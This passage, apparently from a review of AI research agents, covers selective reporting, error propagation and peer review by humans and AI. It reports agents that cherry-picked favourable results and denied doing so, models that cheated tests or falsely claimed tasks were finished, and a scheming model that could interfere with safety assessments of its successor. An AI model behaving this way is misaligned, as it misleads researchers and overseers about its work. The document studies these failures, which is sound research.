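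Models also differed in how much they selected favourable results. With data from a well-known 1994 economics paper, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked statistically favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis either way. Some agents selected their results heavily but claimed that they had not, so asking an agent whether it selected its results is a poor check.

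Readers can correct for selection more easily if they know how many analyses the agent tried and how it chose among them. Ding and colleagues found that 67% of the 24 systems in their survey disclosed this. For the other third, a reader cannot tell whether a reported result is the only one or the best of many. Luo and colleagues' auditor detected selection more reliably when it could read the logs and code as well as the paper.

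### Many analysts, one dataset

An agent that runs only one analysis has chosen it from many defensible ones. Researchers can study such choices by giving several analysts the same data and question. In one study of human researchers, 42 teams with a stated view on immigration used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increases support, while teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduces support.

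Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, repeated this with AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each agent a short statement of belief for or against immigration and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

The reported effects differed by an average of 0.020 between the two groups of agents and 0.028 between the two groups of human teams. But the gap in z-statistics, which measure an estimate in units of its own uncertainty, was much larger for the agents, at 5.7 compared with 0.6 for the human teams. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, so part of the disagreement came from the agents' choices rather than the data.

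Because the system logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see how the gap arose. In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. In later rounds, the groups tried increasingly different analyses, and at the end they tended to choose results that matched their assigned beliefs. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already in a country tended to find a negative effect, while those that used recent arrivals tended to find a positive one. Agents assigned the pro-immigration belief used recent arrivals more often.

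The study also covered three other questions, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Reviewers could rarely tell that anything was wrong. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports. Each report in a sample of 40 also went to three human reviewers with advanced statistical training, and 31 of the 40 were passed by a majority of their reviewers.

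That pass rate is not strong evidence that the analyses were sound. Reviewers saw a summary of the method, about as detailed as in a published paper, but not the code, so they could not have seen a bug like the unconverted interval. They also agreed with each other only slightly more than by chance, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study does show that a reader of an ordinary paper is unlikely to recognise selection.

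Researchers disagree about how easily a user can push an agent towards a conclusion. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which agents inflated their estimates after explicit prompting, but hints at the desired direction had only modest effects. In their own experiment, a user's statement of belief was enough to shift the agents' conclusions. Their agents could choose from 100 models, which left more room for selection than a single analysis would. The effect also appeared with GPT-5.4 in a different coding tool, so it is not limited to one language model.

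To show how unusual a reported result is, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed the AI review. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from this collection, the m-value of a reported result t is

m(t) = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}.

If 25 of 1,000 acceptable analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, the reported result's m-value would be 2 × 0.025 = 0.05. Unlike a p-value, which reflects how the result might vary if the same analysis were run on new data, the m-value reflects how it might vary with another analysis of the same data. For the immigration question, the uncertainty from the choice of analysis was much larger than the uncertainty from the data. The central 95% of estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

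Among the human teams' analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection. Among the teams' statistically significant results, the share was 40%. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that did not appear in the agents' collection, so the excess could also arise because people use methods that agents rarely use.

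The m-value also can't show which analysis is right. If most agents failed to convert the limits of a confidence interval, the one agent that did convert them would look like the outlier. The measure is most useful for finding claims that depend heavily on one choice, so that someone can check whether that choice was justified.

This kind of check has become cheap. One agent's 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and the whole collection for the immigration question cost about $100, while the human study needed dozens of research teams. But searching for a convenient result is now just as cheap, and someone who does that needs to publish only the last analysis.

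### From estimate to explanation

Analysts who accept the same result may still disagree about what it means. Two of Miao and colleagues' agents found almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The other attributed it to differences between countries and planned a new analysis to control for them. Either response could be reasonable on its own, but an agent that looks for alternative explanations only when a result conflicts with its beliefs will end up with a biased set of conclusions.

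Agents can also generalise too far. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents' attempts at the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, reviewed by the researchers who wrote those papers. One agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought the results came from choices made after the fact and found the text so hedged that he struggled to tell what the agent had done. Each rejected the paper he reviewed, though two reviews can't show how common these faults are.

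An agent's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right. Eulig argues in a 2026 position paper, *Correct answer, wrong mechanism*, that AI scientists defend general claims that their own data contradict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that agents may misrepresent their work without inventing numbers. A wrong explanation can pass a test that compares only the final answer with a known result, and the error matters most when someone applies the explanation to a new case.

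An agent could make the same mistake with the food-delivery study. The number of orders per worker can rise because more customers order lunch in the heat, or because fewer workers are willing to go out in it. A city that wants to protect workers might respond differently in each case. The agent receives only the results of the original statistical models, with no records of individual workers, so it cannot tell which explanation is right. If it converts all three numbers correctly but writes that heat makes people order more food, it has still made an error. The sentence takes a minute to rewrite, but a checker who only recalculates the percentages will not find the error.

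## How errors pass into later steps and later work

An error such as the wrong sentence about heat and lunch orders does much more damage once a city has planned its worker protections around it or another agent has based a new study on it.

### Thirty steps in a row

If an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and an error at one step does not affect the others, the chance that all n steps are free of errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2% and 30 steps, this is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so the agent would make at least one error in nearly half of its projects. If the agent or a checker later finds and repairs half of all errors, the effective rate falls to 1%, and about 74% of projects end with no errors.

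Real errors tend to cluster, so the formula, which treats them as independent, can be too pessimistic. If the agent makes no errors in half of its projects and errs at 4% of steps in the other half, the average rate is still 2%, but about 65% of projects are free of errors instead of 55%. Similarly, one misread instruction may cause ten wrong steps in one project, which raises the average error rate without affecting any other project.

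The formula can also overestimate the share of clean projects. An error rate measured on short tasks may be too low for long ones, where an agent has more files and earlier decisions to keep track of. If the rate is 2% for the first 15 steps and 5% for the last 15, only 34% of projects are clean. Two steps can also each be correct but produce an error when combined, for example when one saves the leaf classifier's accuracy as a fraction and the next reads it as a percentage.

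The number of errors is a poor guide to the damage they do. In the leaf project, the agent might early on record the wrong publication year for a paper it never uses again, which does no harm. It might also swap the labels of the two classifiers in the last table and so recommend the worse one. Under the weakest-link rule, a faulty step undermines every claim that depends on it but no others. Early errors are more dangerous on average only because more work usually depends on the early steps.

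Later steps can also make it harder to see where an error began. *AgentTrace* (2026), which describes a way to trace failures in groups of agents, gives an example about transformers, the design behind most language models. One agent writes that simpler components are replacing attention, a central part of the design, although its sources describe improvements to attention. A second agent concludes that the field is moving away from attention, and a third writes that transformers are becoming obsolete. A language model asked to find the original error picked the second agent's conclusion. Someone who relied on that answer would correct the conclusion but leave the first agent's false note in the files for the next report.

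### Where the first errors fall

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) presents 558 step-by-step records of AI systems working on scientific tasks. The 124 tasks cover drug discovery, materials science, genomics and the scientific literature, and range from looking up the molecular weight of aspirin to proposing an existing drug as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. For each step, the record includes the model's reasoning, any tool use and its result, any error, and the model's stated confidence. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task, and smaller models attempted some of them.

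Of the 116 runs with at least one recorded error, 68.1% had their first error at the first step. Bansal and Balaji suggest that monitoring the first tool calls could therefore prevent most failures. They also warn that their set-up partly causes the pattern, because an agent's first substantive action in it is usually a tool call. The runs were also short. Half of those by the three leading models had no more than two steps, which left little room for a first error to come late.

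The suggestion also depends on the recorded errors causing the failures, and there is little evidence in the data that they do. Claude Opus 4.6 made about 30 times as many errors per run as GPT-5.4 (2.5 compared with 0.08), but an AI judge rated similar shares of their runs as successful (83.9% and 88.6%), and the difference could be due to chance. Bansal and Balaji also tried five statistical methods for predicting success from features such as the number of steps and errors. None was more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

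A likely reason is that most of the recorded errors were easy to see. The software logged an error when a tool failed, and a broader count added cases in which the agent used words such as "mistake" or "let me correct". An agent that confidently analysed the wrong dataset would leave no errors in the log. Only one of the 688 errors found this way was a fabrication, even though most runs used simulated web search, with the models answering from memory. The 68.1% therefore reflects when visible errors occur, and silent errors may follow a different pattern.

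### Whether agents correct their own errors

Agents seem to recover well from visible errors, since Claude Opus 4.6 could hardly have succeeded so often if every failed tool call had ruined a run. The records have a field for whether the agent recovered, but Bansal and Balaji do not report a recovery rate.

Silent errors are harder to correct because the agent first has to notice that something is wrong, and experimental results are often its best chance to do so. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which agents solved laboratory problems, such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution. The agents could run experiments, some simulated and some on real equipment, but they sometimes ignored the results. An agent that does this can keep relying on a wrong first guess through any number of experiments.

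Agents that answer questions by searching many sources have a similar weakness. According to *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), some failures begin with a wrong candidate answer that survives later checks. In one run, the agent had an incomplete list of fruits and had drawn an unsupported conclusion about bananas. To recover, it decided to break the problem into smaller steps and search for them one at a time, which changed its way of working but did not address either factual error.

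In other runs, the agent reached the right answer from evidence that did not support it, and that evidence may mislead another agent that reuses it.

The assumed repair rate of half of all errors is therefore probably too low for crashes and too high for silent errors. Lee and colleagues' logs are consistent with this, since the agents often noticed a missed requirement but didn't fix it.

### Values that everyone copies

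When a project ends, other researchers may reuse its results, data, code or individual numbers, often without the notes that would explain them. A correct number can become wrong in the process. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) examines datasets that people or programs have assembled from published papers to train AI models. One example is the critical temperature of a superconductor, below which it conducts electricity without resistance. Some papers report the temperature at which resistance starts to drop, others the midpoint of the drop, and others the point where resistance reaches zero. All three numbers may be right in their own papers, but a dataset that puts them in one column presents them as the same quantity.

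Datasets can also contain many plain errors. *LitMOF* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) cites analyses that found substantial structural errors in nearly half of the entries in databases of metal-organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals. Researchers use these databases to screen for promising materials and to train models, so the errors affect both. Repairs are slow because someone has to reconstruct the correct structure from crystal data and from descriptions scattered across the original papers.

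Some errors of this kind last for decades. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, used an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. Its predictions repeatedly differed from values in a widely used reference database that is more than 75 years old, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Pios at first assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original papers, he found the errors were in the database. The model's predictions also helped uncover a typo in an older paper and inaccurate measurements that modern reference works had copied from studies about a century old.

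Qazinform does not name the database or say what work the wrong values had affected, so the case is better evidence of how long such errors can last than of how much harm they do. The harm probably varies a great deal. A chemist who boils the liquid will soon notice a wrong value, but someone who trains another model on that value may never find out.

A model can help find errors in its own training data because it learns a pattern from thousands of molecules, and a few wrong values hardly change that pattern but lie far from it. Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022) trained a model that predicted boiling points to within about 6 °C, and found that it also helped them identify errors in its training data. A model of that accuracy can expose an entry that is wrong by 60 degrees, but not one that is wrong by 2. If every measurement in the data were 10 degrees too high, the model would reproduce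 the error, so comparing its predictions with the data would not reveal it. A disagreement may also mean that a molecule is unusual, and only the original evidence can settle which value is right.

Another set of bad values also came to light through disagreement. Brett Pollard, a chemist, and his colleagues found around 20 papers that credited the World Health Organization or the US Environmental Protection Agency with drinking-water standards for metals such as lithium and calcium. Neither body had ever set such standards, Pollard says in the Undark opinion article *Scientific Journals Need Dedicated Fact-Checkers* (2026). Some of the citations are older than ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of them. Researchers may have copied the numbers from one another without opening the supposed source.

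Pollard's group checked the official sources only because the papers gave different numbers. If all 20 papers had copied the same invented value, each would have seemed to confirm it.

### One program and five retractions

Software can carry the same error into several studies. In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute used X-ray measurements of crystals to derive and publish the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across the membranes of bacteria. The group published further structures over the next few years. In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of a related protein, which looked very different from the group's structure of MsbA.

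Chang went back to his data and found the cause in a program that his laboratory used to process measurements. The program swapped two columns of numbers, which reversed the sign of the differences between them and led the group to a structure with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. The program had reported no error, and its output had looked enough like a protein to convince the group and its reviewers.

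Chang and his colleagues retracted five papers, three of them in *Science*. According to the journal's news report of December 2006, 364 publications had cited the 2001 paper, and a group whose biochemical experiments contradicted the structure had struggled to get its results published. The error had therefore made correct work look wrong, a harm that a count of wasted experiments would leave out.

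The same program had processed the data for all five papers, so they could not confirm one another. Running the program again would have reproduced every structure with the same error. An outside measurement exposed the error five years after the first paper.

Research agents make this kind of reuse easier. An agent can copy a data-processing script into twenty projects in an afternoon, and the script will seem more trustworthy each time it runs without crashing. If there were a list of the projects that use each script, people would at least know which results to recheck when somebody finds a bug.

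### Retracted papers that stay in use

A retraction helps only the readers who hear about it. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider studied 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. The other 94.6% may not all have relied on false results, since some may have cited a part of the paper that was still sound or mentioned the work only in passing.

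Language models can also overlook retractions. Mike Thelwall and colleagues, in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), asked a small version of ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 papers that publishers had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. They repeated each request 30 times. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or other concern. The model is now old, and an agent with a search tool could look up each paper's status, but it has to check again before its notes are reused. If it summarises a paper in March and the publisher retracts the paper in June, a project that starts from the agent's notes in July without another check will repeat the retracted result.

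Checking for retractions also finds only the errors that publishers have acted on. Topaz and colleagues found papers with fabricated references, and publishers had acted on very few of them, so an agent that treated every unretracted paper as sound would accept nearly all of them.

### Errors in published AI papers

Most published errors are less serious than Chang's, but they are common. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. The average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR, both leading AI conferences.

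Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole rise at NeurIPS, because the average would still have risen from 3.8 to 4.9 even if every flag in 2021 was right and only 83.2% were right in 2025.

The checker also misses mistakes, finding 60% of the 90 errors that the team planted in copies of its own papers. If both percentages held for every NeurIPS paper, the true averages would be about 5.3 mistakes per paper in 2021 and 8.2 in 2025. These estimates are rough because they rely on planted errors.

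The study cannot show whether AI caused the increase, because Bianchi and colleagues did not measure which authors had used it. AI writing and coding tools spread during this period, but the field also became far more crowded. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, so authors may have rushed more and reviewers may have had less time for each paper. Longer papers don't fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. Measuring the effect of AI would require comparing similar papers from the same year written with and without it.

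Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a reference to the wrong equation, which does little harm to later research. But in one ICLR paper from 2020, an invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Another paper contained a theorem that a simple counterexample disproves. An agent that reads only the statement of such a theorem could build a new method on it, and experiments that happened to turn out well would hide the problem.

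### Agreement among groups that use the same model

Scientists trust a result more when several groups reach it independently. If the groups all rely on the same AI model, they may agree because the model made the same mistake each time.

Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely at first, and each group has an 80% chance of finding the right one. The table shows how likely an answer is to be right when every group gives it.

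| Where the groups' errors come from | Three groups agree | Ten groups agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each group errs independently | 98.5% | Over 99.99% |
| One shared model, so all are right or all are wrong | 80% | 80% |
| Either of these, with equal probability | 86% | 82% |

In the last row, agreement among ten groups is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three. Ten independent groups would usually include at least one that made an error, so perfect agreement makes a shared source more likely.

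Real groups fall somewhere between the first two rows. Wang and colleagues report that four agents all left out the same control, which suggests that shared errors occur. But Miao and colleagues got opposing conclusions from agents running on a single model just by giving them different beliefs. Groups that share a model may therefore still differ if they give it different instructions and data, but nobody can tell how much from the number of groups alone.

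In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett compare science that depends heavily on AI to a farm that grows a single crop, which may be productive but can lose everything to one pest. Researchers may drift towards the questions and methods that suit their AI tools, and lose the variety of viewpoints that helps to expose mistakes. They may also overestimate how much they understand, for instance by believing they have explored every plausible hypothesis when they have explored only those their tools can test.

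Chemists depended on shared reference works long before they had AI, and a model's predictions exposed boiling-point errors that generations of readers had missed. AI can also make research more varied, because an agent can try 100 different analyses of one dataset for less than two dollars.

This reply is right about what AI makes possible, but it doesn't show that researchers will use AI in that way. Pios found the errors because he kept looking after blaming his model. A laboratory that trusted the database could just as easily have adjusted the model until it gave the accepted values, which would have removed the evidence of the mistake. Messeri and Crockett's concern is strongest where everyone uses the same tool and nobody has a reason to question its answer.

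### Safety research that decides whether to release a model

A developer that uses a safety evaluation to approve a new AI model may act on the result within days, before later work can correct an error. Bowkis and colleagues examine what could go wrong if AI agents do a growing share of safety research, even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

In one plan, people and agents combine many studies into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model will not scheme, that is, secretly pursue a goal of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor, so an error can pass from one generation of models to the next. If each assessment had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations would be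 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chances would probably not stay independent, because a scheming model could interfere with the assessment of its successor.

Errors can also spread through metrics. People now devise most of the metrics that agents try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to devise their own eventually, and a flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that relies on it. For example, an agent might devise a test of honesty that gives high scores to cautious wording. Later studies might then raise the score by teaching models to hedge, and they would report this as progress on honesty.

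Bowkis and colleagues give evidence that current models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. The researchers acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their main claim, which is still a prediction, is about harder tasks, on which people may not recognise a wrong answer.

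A newer and more encouraging paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), tested AI agents on ten known ways models misbehave and compared them with 28 people who had experience in AI safety. As the title indicates, the agents could reduce such failures. However, public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure all ten, and the paper cautions that its results may not extend to the open-ended research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. It also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training. The result is good evidence that agents can help after people have solved the separate problem of deciding what to measure.

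People also make errors of judgement, so leaving the research to them would not remove the problem. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but expect people's errors to be easier to notice and less alike. Developers might also learn from mistakes with weaker models, which are less dangerous. This should work while the models remain similar, but a method that works on models weaker than people may fail on more capable ones.

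Combining evidence poses the same problem whether people or agents do the work. In Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten sound papers that share one assumption, suppose the assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is true, the papers reduce the estimated risk of scheming from 30% to 1%. If it is false, the estimate should stay at 30%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, nearly four times the figure the papers appear to support. More papers based on the same assumption could never bring it below 3%, but a single study that tested the assumption could.

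## Review by people and by AI reviewers

The most familiar way to check research is to have someone read it. A supervisor may read an agent's plan or interim report, and a journal sends the finished paper to peer reviewers, outside experts who advise on whether to publish it. AI systems now do some of this reading. Even a skilled reader can find only the errors visible in what the agent wrote.

### What a paper can reveal

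Some errors are visible in a paper's own numbers. Suppose the leaf paper reports that its classifier correctly labels 90% of the 200 diseased leaves and 95% of the 800 healthy leaves in its test photographs. That makes 180 + 760 = 940 correct labels out of 1,000, or 94%. If the paper gives the overall accuracy as 91%, at least one of its numbers is wrong. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues checked 49 papers on predicting software defects for simple arithmetical and statistical errors (*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, 2019). Sixteen papers had inconsistent counts of right and wrong predictions and seven had statistical errors. One had both, so 22 of the 49 contained an error.

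A program can find some of these errors without understanding the study. If 20 people each give a photograph a whole number of points, the average can't be 3.47, because a total of 69 points gives 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50. The GRIM test checks for impossible averages like this one. Another tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the test results printed beside them. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it processed roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

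An expert may be able to spot a poor design even when all the numbers are consistent. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026), a benchmark of errors planted in papers, includes designs that could not isolate an effect "even with infinite data and perfect measurement". The leaf study would have this flaw if all the diseased leaves were photographed in a greenhouse and all the healthy ones in a field, because the classifier might have learned to recognise the background. A reader could notice the problem only if the paper mentions where the photographs were taken.

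Other errors don't show in the text. The leaf paper could read the same whether the agent tried one version of its method or twenty. It could describe a correct split of the photographs while the code did something else, and a score copied from the wrong run would look as plausible as the right one. A reviewer can ask how many versions the agent tried, but then has to trust the answer. This helps explain why most of Miao and colleagues' human reviewers approved analyses that agents had selected to suit a belief.

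### How many errors journal reviewers find

To measure how many visible errors reviewers find, researchers have planted errors in medical papers. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers commented on about two of them on average.

In a larger trial, published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers. Over 600 *BMJ* reviewers took part, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on peer review and predatory publishers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%. If three reviewers each found 30% and their misses were independent, all three would miss about a third of the major errors.

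These results may understate what reviewers can do, because a reviewer who has already found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. But reviewers also miss many problems that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Training reviewers has not helped much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training, mentoring or feedback on the quality of their reports. The results varied enough that a modest benefit remains possible. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript with or without training. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier,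 2007) examined 2,856 reviews by 306 people and found that neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted better reviews. However, editors' ratings of reviews only indirectly measure how many errors the reviewers found.

Reviewers also disagree about whether a paper is good enough to publish. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Random decisions would have differed on 35%, according to Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. Acceptance by a conference is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

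### AI reviewers and published errors

In an early test on real mistakes, AI reviewers missed most of the errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Their benchmark, SPOT, covers ten fields and includes faulty proofs, duplicated images and inconsistent numbers. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error, so a person would have had to read about 16 flags for each match.

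The average combines very different detection rates for different types of error. With four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images. Son and colleagues also left out every error that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, so even a perfect score on SPOT would not show that a model can find a bug in code.

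A year later, Jayaram and colleagues at Google reported much better results with their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). It divides a paper into sections and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Separate agents check each section, and a final agent combines their reports and tries to remove invented objections. On 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, PAT found 89.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model PAT uses, found 55.2% when given a single request. In one paper, PAT constructed a counterexample to a false claim that Gemini had accepted in its single-request review.

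The improvement since 2025 is probably real but smaller than it looks. Jayaram and colleagues compare their 89.7% with SPOT's original 21.1%, but the 21.1% covers every type of error, including the images on which o3 failed completely. They also used a more lenient grader and acknowledge that the scores are not directly comparable. The papers date from 2024 or later, so some of the retraction notices might have been in a 2026 model's training data.

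Jayaram and colleagues argue that nearly all the authors would have caught their errors if they had used PAT. This assumes that the authors would have recognised the correct objection among any false ones, and the number of false ones in the test was not reported. Jayaram and colleagues' own example of why repeated requests are a poor solution shows the danger. If a model lists ten possible problems each time and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, someone may have to read about 100 objections to find it.

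False alarms need not be so common. People confirmed that 83.2% of the flags raised by Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker were right. The checker used a second model to remove doubtful flags and reported only objective mistakes, not questions of design. It found 66.7% of the mistakes planted in the mathematics and 55.9% of those planted in the text. It also flagged a published paper that overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. It had no search tool, so it must have known the correct size from training.

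Bianchi and colleagues' checker was less reliable at picking out serious mistakes. Human reviewers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead readers. The checker agreed on 62 of these, so someone who read only the mistakes it flagged as substantive would have missed the other 24.

For *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark, models inserted errors into papers, and researchers then removed the errors that were invalid or too easy to find. In a set of papers from outside machine learning, only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remained. AI reviewers can also be misled, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

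### What 733 authors said about an AI reviewer

In early 2026, authors planning to submit papers to ICML, a leading machine learning conference, could have PAT review their manuscript once before the deadline. Of the 733 who answered a survey, 35.4% said that it had identified a significant error in a theoretical result that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of the review. Qazinform reported the first result as 35% saying that the tool "identified errors", which is broader than the survey question, since an author who had corrected only a few small slips should have answered no.

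In a smaller trial at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 11.6% of 124 respondents reported a significant theoretical error. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the share was higher at ICML because its papers are less mathematically rigorous. They had also extended the tool between the two trials, which may explain part of the difference.

Some of these reports are convincing. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months" and had to change or add seven to eight pages. But nobody independently checked the errors reported in the survey, and an author might have spent an hour rewriting a proof that was already correct. New experiments also don't necessarily mean that the old ones were wrong.

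Authors who received a useful review may also have been more likely to respond. The two surveys together had 857 responses, while PAT had reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. The surveys had no comparison group, so we don't know how many errors the authors would have found by themselves in the same time. Authors also could not report errors that both they and the tool had missed.

Only 64.8% of the ICML respondents considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual, but 90.7% found it very or mostly helpful. Feedback with errors can still help authors because they know their own paper and can often dismiss a false objection quickly. An editor with the same report might need hours to work out which objections were right, so the survey is better evidence for giving such a tool to authors than for letting it decide which papers to accept.

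### The same model, another model

An agent can easily review its own work, but it may repeat the reasoning that led to a mistake. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews better in a new session, where it can't see the conversation in which it produced the work. A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added models from other companies as reviewers. The test material was 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors.

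| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Flags that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because flags that identified real but unplanned errors counted as wrong. On a score that combines both columns, a review in a new session was significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review. GPT-5.4's advantage over the new-session review was also not significant on this score.

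Combining reviews from different models made a larger difference. One new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two by Claude found 42.7%. But this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work for which both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

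The two models also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the mixed pair should have found about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%. A different model also raises its own false alarms. In Song's experiment, some reviewers flagged features or tools as non-existent when Claude had mentioned them, perhaps because the reviewers' training data did not cover them.

The advantage of the mixed pair is uncertain because a program matched the reviews to the errors partly by shared words. Twenty of the 30 new-session reviews by Claude in the main comparison were in English, while the descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean, so the program may have missed correct findings by Claude. Claude had also planted the errors on purpose in separate sessions, and a model may be worse at finding the mistakes it makes without noticing.

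The results give some support to adding a capable second model as a reviewer, but little to asking a model to check its work again in the same conversation. Lee and colleagues' agents often accepted their own incomplete work, which is another reason not to rely on self-review.

### When the reviewer knows the answer

Experts who have worked on the same question can notice weaknesses that an ordinary reviewer might miss. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, David Africa and Viet Nguyen each reviewed an agent's attempt at their own unpublished research question. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. On a scale from 1 to 6, Africa gave one paper a 2 and Nguyen gave the other a 1.

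Africa objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and that one of its measures might be circular. Nguyen noticed that the method in the other paper performed much worse on real data than on artificial data, and that the agent had not compared it with competing methods on the real data. A reader could find these problems without the logs, but needed to know what a convincing test would look like.

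The agents' AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, including Nguyen's objection to generalising from a few failed tests. But they had listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents mostly added caveats and made smaller claims instead of redesigning their experiments. This may partly explain why Africa found the paper so heavily hedged.

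The internal AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, however often the agents revised their drafts. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One external AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its praise in their final reports.

The human reviews also weaken the comparison. Africa and Nguyen were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Expert review this deep takes days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers.

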